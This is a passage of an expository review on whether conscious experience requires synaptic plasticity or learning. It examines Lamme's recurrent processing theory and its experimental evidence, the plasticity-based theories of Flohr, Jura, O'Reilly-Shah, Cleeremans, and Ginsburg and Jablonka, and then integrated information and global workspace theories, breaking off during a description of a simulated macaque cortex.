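In 2006, Lamme called recurrence the key neural ingredient of consciousness and suggested that we could even define consciousness as recurrent processing. Plasticity was his reason for thinking that recurrence is special, but his argument doesn't make it necessary for experience. By his suggested definition, the viewer whose synapses were locked by a drug would still be conscious as long as the recurrent signals continued.

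Lamme also hoped that plasticity would help to explain experience. If we need consciousness to learn, as he concluded, research on the synapses and receptors involved in learning might explain consciousness at the molecular level. *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* treats enhanced plasticity as Lamme's answer to what makes recurrent processing conscious. That is a fair reading of his hopes but slightly stronger than his claims. He listed why recurrence gives rise to experience as an open question, suggested NMDA receptors as a place to look for the answer, and said that the link with learning would not by itself solve the hard problem of why any physical process comes with experience.

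The link with learning led Lamme to predict that learning would follow the colour people experience and not the wavelength reaching the eye, even if they could not report what they had learned. The two can differ, since a sheet of paper looks white in both daylight and candlelight although it reflects different wavelengths. An experimenter could check the prediction by training people with a coloured patch under one light, then testing them under another with two patches, one matching the original in colour and the other in wavelength. If the learning carried over only to the patch with the matching wavelength, the result would count against Lamme. If it carried over to the patch with the matching colour, the result would support his view that learning and experience depend on the same processing, but it would not show that experience requires learning.

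Plasticity became less prominent in later versions of the theory. *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, from 2018, asks whether theories that attribute experience too widely need some missing ingredient, and what it could be. The 2025 summary of Lamme's theory in Mudrik and colleagues said that recurrence mainly serves perceptual organisation, integration and inference. It used "possibly" to qualify both the addition of perceptual learning to that list and the idea that recurrent processing selectively activates NMDA receptors.

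Lamme has more recently emphasized what seeing is like. The brain has some 30 to 40 visual areas that process different kinds of information, yet we see one scene. We also see more than the light alone specifies, as when the brain interprets an ambiguous pattern as an object. Recurrent signals could explain both, because they let neurons that respond to separate features influence one another. This explanation doesn't require synapses to change during the percept.

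*Consciousness as Inference in Time*, a commentary on Lamme's work, accepts that integration contributes to coherent experience but doubts that it separates conscious from unconscious processing. If the brain can integrate features unconsciously, Lamme needs to specify which kind of integration matters for consciousness. Plasticity might have helped him specify it, but he no longer relies on plasticity.

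The 2025 summary also describes the theory as functionalist, meaning that what matters is the function a process performs, and says that recurrent interactions "happen to" perform the relevant functions in most brains. Taken literally, this means a system without recurrence could have experiences if it performed the same functions some other way. Recurrence would then be necessary for experience in brains like ours, but not in every possible system. This affects how Lamme can answer the unfolding argument.

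### Figure and background in the monkey's visual cortex

The earliest evidence came from recordings in V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eye. Suppose a screen is full of short lines that slant left, except in one square region where they slant right. A person sees a square against a background. But a single V1 neuron responds to only a small part of the screen, and experimenters can put the same lines in that part whether it belongs to the square or to the background.

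The neuron's first response is much the same in both cases. Later, it fires more strongly if its part of the screen belongs to the square. The lines in that part are the same either way, so the extra activity must depend on information from neurons that respond to other parts of the screen. That information could come from neighbouring neurons or from higher areas, and both routes count as recurrent processing.

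The figure-ground signal is present in awake monkeys but absent in anaesthetised ones, according to work from 1998 that Lamme cites in Mudrik and colleagues. Neurons in anaesthetised animals still respond selectively to simple and complex features, so the anaesthetic removes the figure-ground signal while leaving much of the feedforward response. But anaesthetics also affect many other processes, any of which could explain the loss of experience.

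Supèr and colleagues linked the later activity to whether an awake monkey reported the figure. But in the second part of the experiment, they added more catch trials, in which no figure appeared, and this made the monkeys more cautious about reporting one. The later activity now occurred even on some trials in which the monkey failed to report a figure that was present. Lamme argued that the monkey might have seen the figure on these trials but applied a stricter standard before responding.

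Lamme has said that this finding inspired his view that local recurrence is sufficient for experience. The finding fits that view but does not establish it, because the monkeys might have had the signal and seen nothing. The evidence that recurrence is necessary is somewhat better, since the monkeys tended not to report figures when the signal was missing. But the experimenters only recorded the signal, and showing that experience depends on it would require disrupting it.

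### Masking

One way to disrupt recurrent processing is with a mask, a second picture that hides the first. Masking can leave viewers unable to tell whether the first picture appeared. Researchers express this as a sensitivity, or *d*′, of zero, which means that people say "yes" equally often whether or not the picture is present. In the studies that Lamme reviewed, masked pictures still activated neurons in V1, in the inferior temporal cortex (a high-level visual area), and in frontal and motor areas, but only for about as long as the picture was on the screen. The mask removed the later activity, including the figure-ground signal in monkey V1.

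Experiments on people gave similar results. In Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme cites a 2007 study in which recurrent processing distinguished visible stimuli from masked ones. Together with the monkey recordings, this is good evidence that the feedforward sweep can travel far without the viewer seeing anything.

Masking is weaker evidence that the loss of recurrence prevents experience, because a mask also shortens the activity of high-level neurons. The visibility of a masked face correlates strongly with how long face-selective neurons stay active. Perhaps experience requires prolonged activity, and recurrence is just the usual way of prolonging it. Lamme raised this possibility himself and proposed interrupting feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective neurons, to find out whether their activity could sustain an experience without recurrence.

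Another alternative is that experience requires activity above a certain strength. Experimenters can make a stimulus invisible by showing the two eyes opposite colours, which cancel when the brain combines them. Lamme's review reports that the invisible stimulus activates the same areas as a visible one, but more weakly. A threshold theory explains this result easily, while a recurrence theorist has to show that the weaker activity also involved less feedback.

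### Magnetic stimulation at different delays

Transcranial magnetic stimulation gives experimenters more control over timing. A magnetic pulse passes through the scalp and briefly disrupts activity in the cortex below. According to the studies Lamme summarised, a pulse over V1 and adjacent areas about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears can prevent the person from seeing it. By that time, the feedforward sweep has passed through V1 and reached much of the rest of the cortex.

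Lamme also reported that pulses over higher areas took effect at earlier delays than pulses over V1. This is what one would expect if higher areas send a signal back to V1 and the pulse over V1 disrupts its arrival. If the pulses worked by stopping the sweep, the effective delay should instead be earlier over V1, because the sweep reaches V1 first.

A magnetic pulse over a brain area that processes motion can make people see a moving flash when nothing is there. In a related experiment in 2001, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh added a second, weaker pulse over V1. When it came shortly after the first, people often failed to see the flash or its motion. Activity in the motion area was apparently not enough to produce the experience, and the timing suggested that a signal had to get back to V1.

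Pulses over V1 sometimes leave people able to guess a feature of a stimulus that they deny seeing. In these cases, the pulse seems to affect experience more than basic processing of the stimulus.

These experiments come closer than the recordings to showing that recurrence is necessary, because they interfere with the brain at a chosen moment. But V1 may still be sending signals forward at 100 milliseconds, and the pulse would disrupt those too. The pulse may also affect V1's own activity, whatever its source. The reversed order of the delays makes feedback the more likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from either of these effects.

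None of these methods separates recurrence from plasticity either. If a mask, an anaesthetic or a magnetic pulse stops a recurrent exchange, it also prevents the synaptic changes that the exchange would have caused. All of this evidence is therefore consistent both with the view that experience requires those changes and with the view that the recurrent signals alone are enough.

### Does seeing the gist need feedback?

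People can often tell what kind of scene a picture shows, such as a beach or a street, after a very brief glimpse. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a commentary from the California Institute of Technology, argues that they may consciously perceive this gist through feedforward processing alone. If so, some visual experiences do not require recurrence.

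Defenders of Lamme's theory can reply that it already includes scene gist among the features that the sweep extracts unconsciously. A person who says "a beach" usually does so several hundred milliseconds after the picture appears, after recurrent processing has begun. The speed at which the brain identifies the scene therefore shows how quickly the information becomes available, but not when the experience starts.

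The reply is sound, but it shows only that the usual evidence is inconclusive. To settle the point, an experimenter would have to block recurrent processing and test whether people still saw the gist. Correct guesses would not be enough, since people can guess features of things they do not see. If people reliably reported *seeing* a beach, and recordings showed no recurrent activity, that would be strong evidence against Lamme's claim that recurrent processing is necessary. But it would be hard to prove that no recurrent activity remained.

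### Recurrence without experience

The same commentary cites recurrent activity in the visual cortex when people or animals do not consciously see an object. Its evidence comes from perceptual suppression, in which an object stays in front of the eyes but the viewer stops consciously seeing it. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye receives a different picture, and the viewer typically sees one for a few seconds and then the other.

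This objection concerns whether recurrence is sufficient for experience. Even if recurrence can occur without experience, experience might still require it, along with other things. Lamme often answers such cases by saying that people may have experienced the stimulus without being able to report it. That answer is less convincing here because his own 2006 review classifies binocular rivalry, like masking, as a true manipulation of experience rather than a failure of report.

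Lamme could instead say that the recurrence was too weak. In 2006 he referred to recurrent interactions of "sufficient strength", which leaves room for weak recurrence without experience. But he gave no figure, so a defender could dismiss any counterexample as too weak after the fact. The evidence from rivalry was also mixed at the time. In monkeys, neurons in V1 responded to the suppressed picture while higher areas followed what the animal saw, but brain scans of people showed V1 activity that closely followed the picture they saw.

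In his contribution to Mudrik and colleagues' paper, Dehaene makes a similar objection using newer recordings. Roelfsema's group showed monkeys a dot so faint that they saw it only some of the time, and recorded from V1, V4 (a later visual area) and the prefrontal cortex. Both visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Prefrontal activity rose suddenly when the monkeys reported a dot, even on trials without one. Dehaene concludes that these visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception.

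The experiment is a problem for anyone who equates experience with strong activity in the visual cortex. It is less clearly a problem for Lamme, who distinguishes the sweep from recurrent processing, since a strong response could come mainly from the sweep. The prefrontal activity on trials without a dot may reflect either an illusory experience or the decision to report a dot. Still, Lamme's theory predicts that recurrence within the visual cortex will differ between a dot the monkey experiences and one it does not. If careful recordings found no such difference, he would have to claim that the monkeys experienced the dots they did not report.

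### Recurrence in circuits that seem to have no experience

If recurrence is sufficient for experience, Lamme's theory seems to count far too many things as conscious, because feedback loops are common. The CA3 region of the hippocampus has many recurrent connections, and these survive in a thin slice of tissue in a dish. Engineers build recurrent networks in software, and *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* objects that Lamme's theory might require us to call those conscious as well.

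One reply is to accept some of these consequences. In his 2025 summary, Lamme allows that the basic mechanisms of experience could extend to other animals, even insects. Another reply is to require a particular kind of recurrence. In 2006, Lamme drew on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who argued that consciousness depends on how well a system integrates information. On that account, the cortex and thalamus can form a highly complex, interacting whole, while the cerebellum and basal ganglia cannot. Kozuch's more guarded version also avoids attributing experience to every loop, because it is limited to the visual cortex.

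Requiring plasticity as well as recurrence would exclude recurrent networks with fixed connections, but little else. Synapses in a slice of CA3 can strengthen through NMDA receptors, and Clark and Abbott's simulated networks combine recurrence with Hebbian plasticity. If these systems have no experience, recurrence and plasticity together are not sufficient for it. Both could still be necessary, but something else, such as the circuit's size, its organisation or what it represents, would have to explain why a visual cortex has experiences and a slice in a dish does not.

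## Theories that make learning or synaptic change the condition

Lamme treated synaptic change as an effect of recurrent processing. Other theorists make the change itself, or the learning it serves, a condition of experience. Hans Flohr, Bartosz Jura and Vikas O'Reilly-Shah tie experience to change that occurs during the experience. Axel Cleeremans puts more weight on what the brain has already learned. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka treat an animal's ability to learn as evidence that it is conscious, rather than as a condition of consciousness.

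### Assemblies that form in a moment

Flohr, a brain researcher at the University of Bremen, developed his theory in the 1990s while trying to explain general anaesthesia. Anaesthetics act on several different molecular targets, yet they all remove consciousness, so he looked for a step that they all interrupt. Flohr, in *The NMDA receptor and general anaesthetic action*, set out the argument in four steps:

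1. Conscious states depend on the formation of higher-order representations, in which the brain represents its own states.
2. Large assemblies of neurons realise these representations.
3. NMDA synapses in the cortex bind neurons into such assemblies.
4. All general anaesthetics ultimately work by inhibiting this binding.

The idea of an assembly comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In a passage quoted in Shores's *Neuronal Assemblages and Reassemblages in Hans Flohr* (2009), Hebb proposed that repeated stimulation slowly links neurons into a group that can stay active for a short time after the stimulus ends. Flohr needed assemblies that form faster, because experience changes from one moment to the next. He therefore relied on the NMDA receptor's role in fast plasticity, which *Sensations and brain processes* describes as "rapid changes of the connection strengths". When someone sees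 a face, the neurons responding to its parts would briefly strengthen their connections with one another and with neurons that represent the viewer's own state.

The theory can explain why consciousness disappears at a certain depth of anaesthesia. According to Flohr's *An information-processing theory of anesthesia* (1995), NMDA receptor activation determines how fast assemblies form, and a person loses consciousness if and only if the brain's representational activity falls below a critical threshold. A drug that slows assembly formation would have little effect on consciousness until it pushed this activity below the threshold. Flohr explained unconsciousness after brain stem damage in the same way.

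This is a claim about synaptic change during the experience. In another passage that Shores quotes, Flohr wrote that phenomenal states depend on "the rate at which activity-dependent synaptic changes occur", and a rate describes change in progress. But his four steps also allow a weaker reading, in which synaptic change builds the assembly and experience depends on the assembly being active. If a viewer looked at the same face for five seconds, the assembly might form in the first half second and then sustain itself by recurrent firing. Flohr can insist on continued change only if assemblies fall apart so quickly that the brain has to keep rebuilding them, which would fit his description of the representations as transient.

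The main objection is that the slow current through NMDA receptors might be enough to hold an assembly together without any plasticity. A possible answer is Flohr's claim that drugs which block the plastic processes triggered by calcium have anaesthetic properties, as drugs which block the receptor do. Anaesthesia from a drug that stopped only these later steps and left the current alone would be much better evidence for his theory than anaesthesia from a drug like ketamine, which blocks the receptor itself. The drug would also have to leave the rest of the neuron's chemistry undisturbed.

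Flohr's treatment of the other anaesthetics is less convincing. He argued that drugs acting mainly on other targets affect the NMDA synapse indirectly. But the NMDA receptor depends on voltage, so almost anything that quietens the cortex will reduce its activity, whether or not his theory is right.

Flohr also needs Hebbian potentiation to begin faster than it has in experiments, if it is to keep up with a percept.

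### Synaptic traces and felt time

Jura, a biomedical researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, started from the puzzle that experience seems to change constantly, yet anything we experience has to last for a while or we would not notice it. A flickering lamp looks steady if the flashes come quickly enough, because each one persists in experience until the next. The interval at which this happens ranges from under 10 milliseconds in insects to several times that in turtles. In people, visual percepts usually last tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

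Jura concluded that the physical basis of an experience should change and persist at the same time. A spike travels along the neuron without persisting anywhere. A synaptic trace, by which he means a temporary change left by earlier activity, stays at a particular synapse for a particular time. He therefore proposed that the contents of an experience correspond to all the synaptic traces active at that moment, with attention determining how much each contributes. He calls a trace with a characteristic duration a synaptic clock.

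Jura's main example is synaptic tagging, in which weak stimulation changes a synapse briefly and leaves it eligible for a lasting change if the necessary proteins and a signal such as dopamine arrive in time. He generalises from this to traces that last for many different lengths of time, short in sensory areas and longer in areas such as the hippocampus.

Jura also argues from what synapses do. He says neurons transmit information by firing but encode it by changing their synapses, so it is reasonable to look for the contents of experience in what the synapses are encoding. A synapse also integrates information, because whether it changes depends on the timing of activity on both sides and on later chemical signals. Citing Lamme's link between feedback and NMDA receptors, he suggests that recurrence may matter only because of the plasticity it triggers. Jura admits that some of these arguments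 rest on intuition. The encoding argument is the weakest, since a brain could use firing for what it is experiencing now and synapses for what it will need later.

Jura's account of felt time is more distinctive. A brain area whose traces last 50 milliseconds can divide a minute into 1,200 successive moments, while one whose traces last two seconds can divide it into only 30. Someone absorbed in a mathematical problem depends more on the slower areas, so they register fewer changes and afterwards feel that the time went quickly. Jura also infers that we can associate two experiences in memory only if they fall within the same subjective moment. A sound and a flash one second apart would fall in separate moments in a fast sensory area but in the same moment in a slower one, which could link them.

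This could explain why time seems to speed up, but it does not require plasticity, because slow firing patterns could set the length of a moment just as well. To support Jura, an experimenter would have to change how long synaptic traces last without changing the firing, and then show that people's sense of duration changed. Jura says that firing and synaptic activity can't in practice be separated in an intact nervous system.

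His theory also requires change during the experience, though it is less clear what counts as change. A synapse that strengthened a second ago and has stayed at its new strength carries a trace but is not changing. The imaginary drug that locks every synapse would preserve such traces. If experience depends on these traces persisting, the viewer might go on experiencing whatever was in view when the drug took effect. But Jura presumably has to accept that the experience would stop, because he ends by arguing that change is the only dimension of consciousness.

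Jura himself raises the most obvious objection, that synapses also change in dreamless sleep, in the cerebellum (which seems to contribute no experiences), and in simple animals such as the sea slug *Aplysia*, which may not be conscious. His main reply is that he does not claim plasticity is sufficient for experience. He claims that wherever there is experience, how long its contents persist will correlate with some synaptic traces, but traces can also occur without experience. He adds that cerebellar traces might be too short to notice, and that dreamless sleep might be a period in which time passes infinitely fast from the sleeper's point of view.

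The main reply is fair, but he still has no account of what makes some traces conscious. He also allows that experience might correlate with different processes as a memory develops, first chemical tags and later gene activity or neuronal firing. If an experience can depend on firing at any stage, synaptic change is no longer clearly necessary.

### Reconstructing a system from its history

O'Reilly-Shah, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Washington, published his state space theory in 2025. He holds that experience is a process in which recurrent networks reconstruct the history of the world and of their own activity. The theory relies on delay embedding, a mathematical technique that recovers the behaviour of a whole system from repeated measurements of one part of it.

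A pendulum swings back and forth once every two seconds, reaching 10 centimetres on either side of the centre. A camera records its position but not its velocity. When the pendulum is 5 centimetres to the right, we cannot tell from that position alone whether it is moving left or right, but we can if we also know its position half a second earlier. If it was then 8.7 centimetres to the right, it has since reached the end of its swing and is now moving left. If it was 8.7 centimetres to the left, it is moving right.

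If we plot each position against the position half a second earlier, the points form a circle over a full swing. Each point corresponds to exactly one combination of position and velocity, so the series of positions contains the information about velocity, although the camera never measured it. The interval matters because positions exactly one second apart are always mirror images of each other, so the earlier one would add nothing.

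In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this result. Let *x* be the state of a system, φ the rule that moves it forward one step, and ω the quantity being measured. The delay map is a list of *n* successive measurements:

Φ(*x*) = (ω(*x*), ω(φ(*x*)), …, ω(φⁿ⁻¹(*x*)))

If the possible states form a smooth space of *m* dimensions, then under certain technical conditions 2*m* + 1 measurements of almost any quantity are enough to give each state a different list of values, with similar lists for neighbouring states. A pendulum's cycle has one dimension, so the theorem guarantees that three measurements are enough, though two were enough here.

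A recurrent network can do something similar without keeping a list. For example, a unit might halve its activity at every step and then add the new input. Its activity would soon be the latest input, plus half the one before, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The activity of one such unit would not be enough to identify every state of the pendulum, but the activity of several units that mix past inputs in different ways can be.

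O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026), in *Smooth embeddings in contracting recurrent networks driven by regular dynamics*, combined existing theorems to show when this works. A network with state *h*ₜ and input *u*ₜ moves to the state *h*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ₜ, *u*ₜ). The network must be contracting, meaning that if it receives the same inputs from two different starting states, the difference between the states is multiplied by at most ρ < 1 at each step. With ρ = 0.95, less than 1 per cent of the difference is left after 100 steps, so the network's state then depends almost entirely on the inputs it has received.

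The network's state then becomes a function *f* of the state of the outside system, and satisfies

*f*(φ(*x*)) = *F*(*f*(*x*), ω(*x*))

Letting the pendulum move one step and then finding the matching network state gives the same result as updating the network with the camera's measurement. For steady cycles and combinations of cycles, *f* is typically an embedding if the network's activity has more than twice as many dimensions as the system it follows, so at least three for a pendulum or a pure tone and at least five for two independent rhythms. Chaotic systems are harder because the outside system can separate nearby states faster than the network brings its own states together.

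None of this needs plasticity. The theorems assume that *F* is fixed, and O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella say the theorems do not apply if the network's connections change about as fast as its activity. The result holds for a brain over periods too short for its synapses to change much. Embedding doesn't strictly need recurrence either, since a chain of delay lines could store successive measurements and pass them on. According to the theory, though, the cortex mainly uses the recurrent method.

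Learning may help a network find a good embedding. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella cite Uribarri and Mindlin, who trained recurrent networks to predict one variable of a chaotic system. Of the networks that trained successfully, 94 per cent had internal activity with the correct topological structure, and those with the wrong structure made larger errors. But a network could learn the embedding and then use it with fixed connections. The result therefore supports a role for past change, not O'Reilly-Shah's stronger claim.

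### What plasticity adds to the embedding

O'Reilly-Shah holds that experience is the process of reconstruction itself, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. *Computational Dynamic Monism* (O'Reilly-Shah, 2026) places this process in *plastic* recurrent networks. Low-level networks embed sensory activity, higher networks embed the activity of the lower ones, and at the top the system embeds its own embedding. *State Space Theory as a Unifying Framework for Consciousness* adds that changes in gain (how strongly neurons respond to their inputs) determine which reconstructions influence the whole system.

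The theory is attractive partly because it offers an account of the structure of experience. In *Consciousness Is a Verb*, an essay he published online as vors, O'Reilly-Shah identifies the experience of red with an ongoing reconstruction that moves through a three-dimensional space of colours. Stimuli that tend to have similar consequences should lie close together in this space. Two physically different lights should look the same if the brain cannot tell their consequences apart, and some pairs of different lights do look the same. The theory also explains why experience seems to extend over time, since each state of the network already contains a stretch of history.

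Closer To Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, a summary that O'Reilly-Shah checked in March 2026, says that plasticity changes which function a network computes. A network with fixed connections moves between states, but always responds in the same way to the same input from the same state. If a plastic network is shown a face, returns to its earlier pattern of activity and is shown the face again, its response may differ because the first showing altered its synapses. O'Reilly-Shah describes this as moving through "function space" and treats it as part of what consciousness is. He also uses it to argue that no fixed feedforward network could match a plastic recurrent one indefinitely.

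O'Reilly-Shah also requires change during the experience, but his distinction between plastic and fixed networks depends partly on how we describe them. In Clark and Abbott's equations, connection strengths are extra variables that evolve alongside the neurons' activity. Described this way, the plastic network also follows one fixed rule, but in a larger space of states. O'Reilly-Shah could reply that the physical difference is still real, because connections change in only one of the networks. That is true, but he then has to explain why a change in connections matters for experience when a change in firing does not.

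The mathematics can't yet supply the explanation, and O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella say that formalising the role of plasticity remains open. They also limit their results to the early stages of perception, where contraction is plausible, while the theory places consciousness at higher stages. Contraction rules out binocular rivalry, because a contracting network settles into one response to a given input and cannot alternate between two. The theorems therefore make it credible that sensory circuits embed their inputs, but they give no mathematical support to the theory's two larger claims, about plasticity and about consciousness.

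In another essay, *The Hierarchy and the Apex*, O'Reilly-Shah discusses an objection he calls the threshold problem, which is to explain why the retina, the spinal cord and the cerebellum don't have experiences of their own when they all contain recurrent circuits. He can answer that they lack the upper levels of the hierarchy, where a system embeds its own embedding. This answer is better than Jura's because it is based on something the cerebellum lacks. But it relies on organisation rather than plasticity, which the cerebellum has plenty of. A critic could therefore drop the plasticity requirement, keep the hierarchy and still exclude the same circuits.

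### Learning to redescribe one's own states

Cleeremans, a psychologist at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, assumes that neural activity is unconscious by default, so he sets out to explain how a brain becomes conscious. He proposes that it learns to be conscious by forming representations of its own representations and by coming to care about some of its states more than others.

A thermostat responds to temperature without knowing that it does. Cleeremans makes the same point about a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, the network had to answer "Roberto". Nothing in the coding of the names indicated who was Italian, yet some internal units came to represent nationality because that helped the network produce the right answers. Cleeremans uses Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's phrase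 for such knowledge, which was in the system but not *for* the system, because the network could use it but not examine it.

An engineer could easily build a thermostat that reports its own settings, but Cleeremans denies that this would make it conscious. The report would be one more output, and the thermostat would still have no preference between a hot room and a cold one. On his view, it would come closer to being conscious if it developed preferences through learning.

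The central process is redescription, which *Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, illustrates with three neurons. If neuron A regularly drives neuron B, the connection between them contains information about that relationship, but no other part of the brain can use it. A third neuron, C, can come to represent the relationship and so make it available elsewhere. Cleeremans and colleagues think the brain does this constantly and unconsciously as it tries to predict its own activity, the effects of its actions, and other people's behaviour. Learning about other people matters because they provide a model of what it is to be an agent, which the brain can then apply to itself.

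*Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) describes a computer model of the basic mechanism with two networks. A first-order network receives a stimulus and learns to classify it. A second-order network receives the activity of every unit in the first-order network and learns to judge whether the classification was correct. Training adjusts each network according to its own errors, so the second-order network learns which patterns of first-order activity tend to accompany a correct classification.

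A system with this design can perform well while judging its own performance poorly. This resembles blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to objects they say they do not see. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* discusses Pasquali and colleagues' simulations of blindsight and two other tasks. Some used wagering, in which the system bets on its own answers. The second-order network's judgements improved gradually as the first-order network learned its task.

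The model shows that judging one's own answers can be a separate skill that has to be learned. It doesn't show that experience depends on this skill, and it doesn't support the claim that experience requires recurrence or ongoing changes in connections. Timmermans and colleagues say both networks can be simple feedforward networks. The second-order network would also keep making its judgements if a programmer fixed all the connections after training.

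Cleeremans's claim is most naturally read as requiring past change, since he says that experiences occur only in those who have *learned* to know their own states. But Cleeremans and colleagues also list continuously learning systems among the things that awareness depends on, and they assume that the brain learns all the time, whether we want it to or not. That would be true of every living brain, so they do not have to say what would happen if the learning stopped. If the imaginary drug locked a viewer's synapses for one second, the brain would keep the redescriptions it had already learned, and nothing in the two-network model suggests that the experience would end.

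Cleeremans and colleagues support the theory with examples of learning changing experience. Wine tastes different to an expert. Skilled readers who count the letter F in a passage often miss the ones in "of", because they no longer notice such short words. People find it harder to tickle themselves than to tickle someone else, because the brain predicts the effects of its own movements. These examples show that learning shapes *what* we experience. The theorists recognise that they are making a more radical claim, that without learning we would not experience anything *at all*. They also concede that there is little direct evidence that the brain learns about itself.

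The most serious objection comes from the assembled copy of a viewer's brain, which would have the same redescriptions and preferences as the original without having learned them. If the copy had experiences, learning would be only the usual way to acquire what experience requires. Cleeremans considers a related case, an agent designed to have memories and emotional values but no experience. He replies that such an agent would be a mere simulation, and that any real agent with motives it had developed for itself would have experiences much like ours. His reply repeats the requirement that the motives be self-developed without showing why their origin should matter. The example of the talking thermostat doesn't show this either, because the thermostat has no preferences, learned or otherwise.

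Another difficulty is that redescription can look too easy, because every layer of a neural network redescribes the layer below it. Cleeremans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a true metarepresentation must also represent the relationship between the two. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* goes further, proposing that a metarepresentation should represent the computation itself, for example through the pattern of a network's connection strengths. The second-order network in the model receives only the activity of the units, so it might learn to recognise a likely mistake without representing anything about how the first-order network works.

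### Learning as a sign of consciousness

In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, the neurobiologist Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Jablonka asked when consciousness first evolved. To answer this, they needed a way to tell which animals have it, and they used a capacity they call unlimited associative learning as the test.

An animal with this capacity can learn what a new combination of features means even when each feature means nothing alone. It can connect events separated in time, build new associations on old ones, and relearn whether something is good or bad. A bee that learned to visit flowers of a certain colour only when they also had a certain scent would show part of this capacity. Ginsburg and Jablonka find the full capacity in most vertebrates, some arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses.

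Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that open-ended learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, requires several abilities that many researchers associate with even the simplest consciousness. The animal has to combine features into a whole, attend to some things over others, hold information over time, assign values flexibly, and distinguish itself from the world. An animal that can learn this way probably has all of these abilities, and so is probably conscious.

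This comes closest to the requirement that a conscious system be able to change, but Ginsburg and Jablonka treat the ability as a marker of consciousness rather than a necessary condition for it. A resting animal can have experiences without learning from them, and their view allows that a person who had lost the ability through brain damage could still have experiences. An experience without synaptic change would therefore refute Flohr's theory but not Ginsburg and Jablonka's.

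Open-ended learning without experience would weaken Ginsburg and Jablonka's case. People seem to do some simple forms of learning unconsciously, and a critic may suspect that the more complex forms could also happen unconsciously, or that a machine could be built to perform them without experience. Ginsburg and Jablonka can answer that the marker is the whole set of abilities working together, so one kind of learning occurring unconsciously doesn't count against it. This answer is reasonable for animals, whose brains are related to ours, but it is less helpful for judging a machine, which might learn the same things by quite different means.

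## The case that experience needs no synaptic change

Several leading theories define experience without reference to synaptic change. On these accounts, an experience depends on how the brain's circuits are connected and what they are doing at that moment. Learning may have built the circuits, and the experience may alter them afterwards, but no connection has to strengthen or weaken while the experience lasts.

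### Causes and effects in the present state

Proponents of integrated information theory start from features they think every possible experience has, such as being a single whole, and infer what a physical system must be like to account for them. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, identify an experience with the "cause–effect structure" of a system in its current state. This structure is how the current states of the system and its parts constrain the system's own past and future states.

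Two units, A and B, might each switch on if the other was on a moment earlier. Blocking the signals in either direction would then change what the pair can do, so integrated information theory counts the pair as a whole. If A drives B but B does not drive A, blocking signals from B to A changes nothing, and the pair has no integrated information. The same is true of any network without loops, however large, so the theory requires recurrent connections.

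The theory also counts connections that no signal is using. If A and B are both off, B would have switched on if A had been on, and this unrealised possibility is part of the structure. Melanie Boly, who presents the theory in Mudrik and colleagues, says that what matters is a state of causal "readiness", whether or not the neurons are active. She includes the prediction that a change in connectivity should alter experience even if activity hardly changes.

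Connection strengths are therefore unusually important in integrated information theory, but only their present values matter. A's effect on B is the same whether their connection reached its strength a minute ago or has always had it, so the assembled copy of a viewer's brain would have the same experience as the original. Albantakis and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, which rules out plasticity as a further condition.

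They also deny that change is essential to experience. One experience usually seems to flow into the next, but they argue that dreams, meditation or drugs can produce states without any sense of change. Jura held the opposite view, that change is the only dimension of consciousness. An experience that seems static could still depend on changing synapses, so such states do not refute him.

Learning can still influence what people experience. Song, Haun and Tononi (2017), in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, tested whether the strength of sideways connections in the visual cortex affects how far apart two points look. They flashed two dots together, one above the other, 275 times in two minutes to try to strengthen the connections between the neurons responding to each dot. Thirty participants then compared distances on the trained side of the screen with distances on the other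 side.

Dots at the trained positions now looked 7.2 per cent closer together at the separation that produced the largest effect for each person. Choosing the separation this way probably inflates that figure. The average was 3.5 per cent at the separation that produced the largest effect for the whole group. The effect shrank when the dots were closer together or further apart, as one would expect if it depended on connections of a limited length.

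Song and colleagues did not measure synapses, and they could not rule out changes in attention or in other connections. If their explanation is right, past plasticity changed the content of a later experience. The result does not show that the synapses had to be changing while people looked at the test dots. It also doesn't favour integrated information theory over its rivals, because stronger connections would also change the neurons' activity.

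*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* proposes a test that needs no training. Less visual cortex corresponds to the blind spot, so integrated information theory can be taken to predict that people experience less space there. The prediction depends on how the cortex is connected, whether or not learning produced the difference.

### Global workspace theory and ignition

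Global workspace theory gives connection strengths a smaller role. Dehaene ties consciousness to the brain-wide availability of information. This availability comes about through ignition, a sudden burst of activity that spreads through a network of frontal, parietal and other areas and sustains itself for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

This definition does not include synaptic change. Dehaene expects ignition when new information enters the workspace, but that information can enter through a new pattern of firing, without synaptic change. Ignition can also begin without a stimulus, as when someone remembers a face with their eyes closed. Synapses may have stored the memory for years, but recalling it does not require them to change again.

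### A simulated cortex with fixed connections

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh, Dehaene and colleagues (2025) simulated ignition in macaque cortex. Their model has 40 cortical areas, each with two groups of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory neurons. The connections between areas follow anatomical measurements from monkeys.

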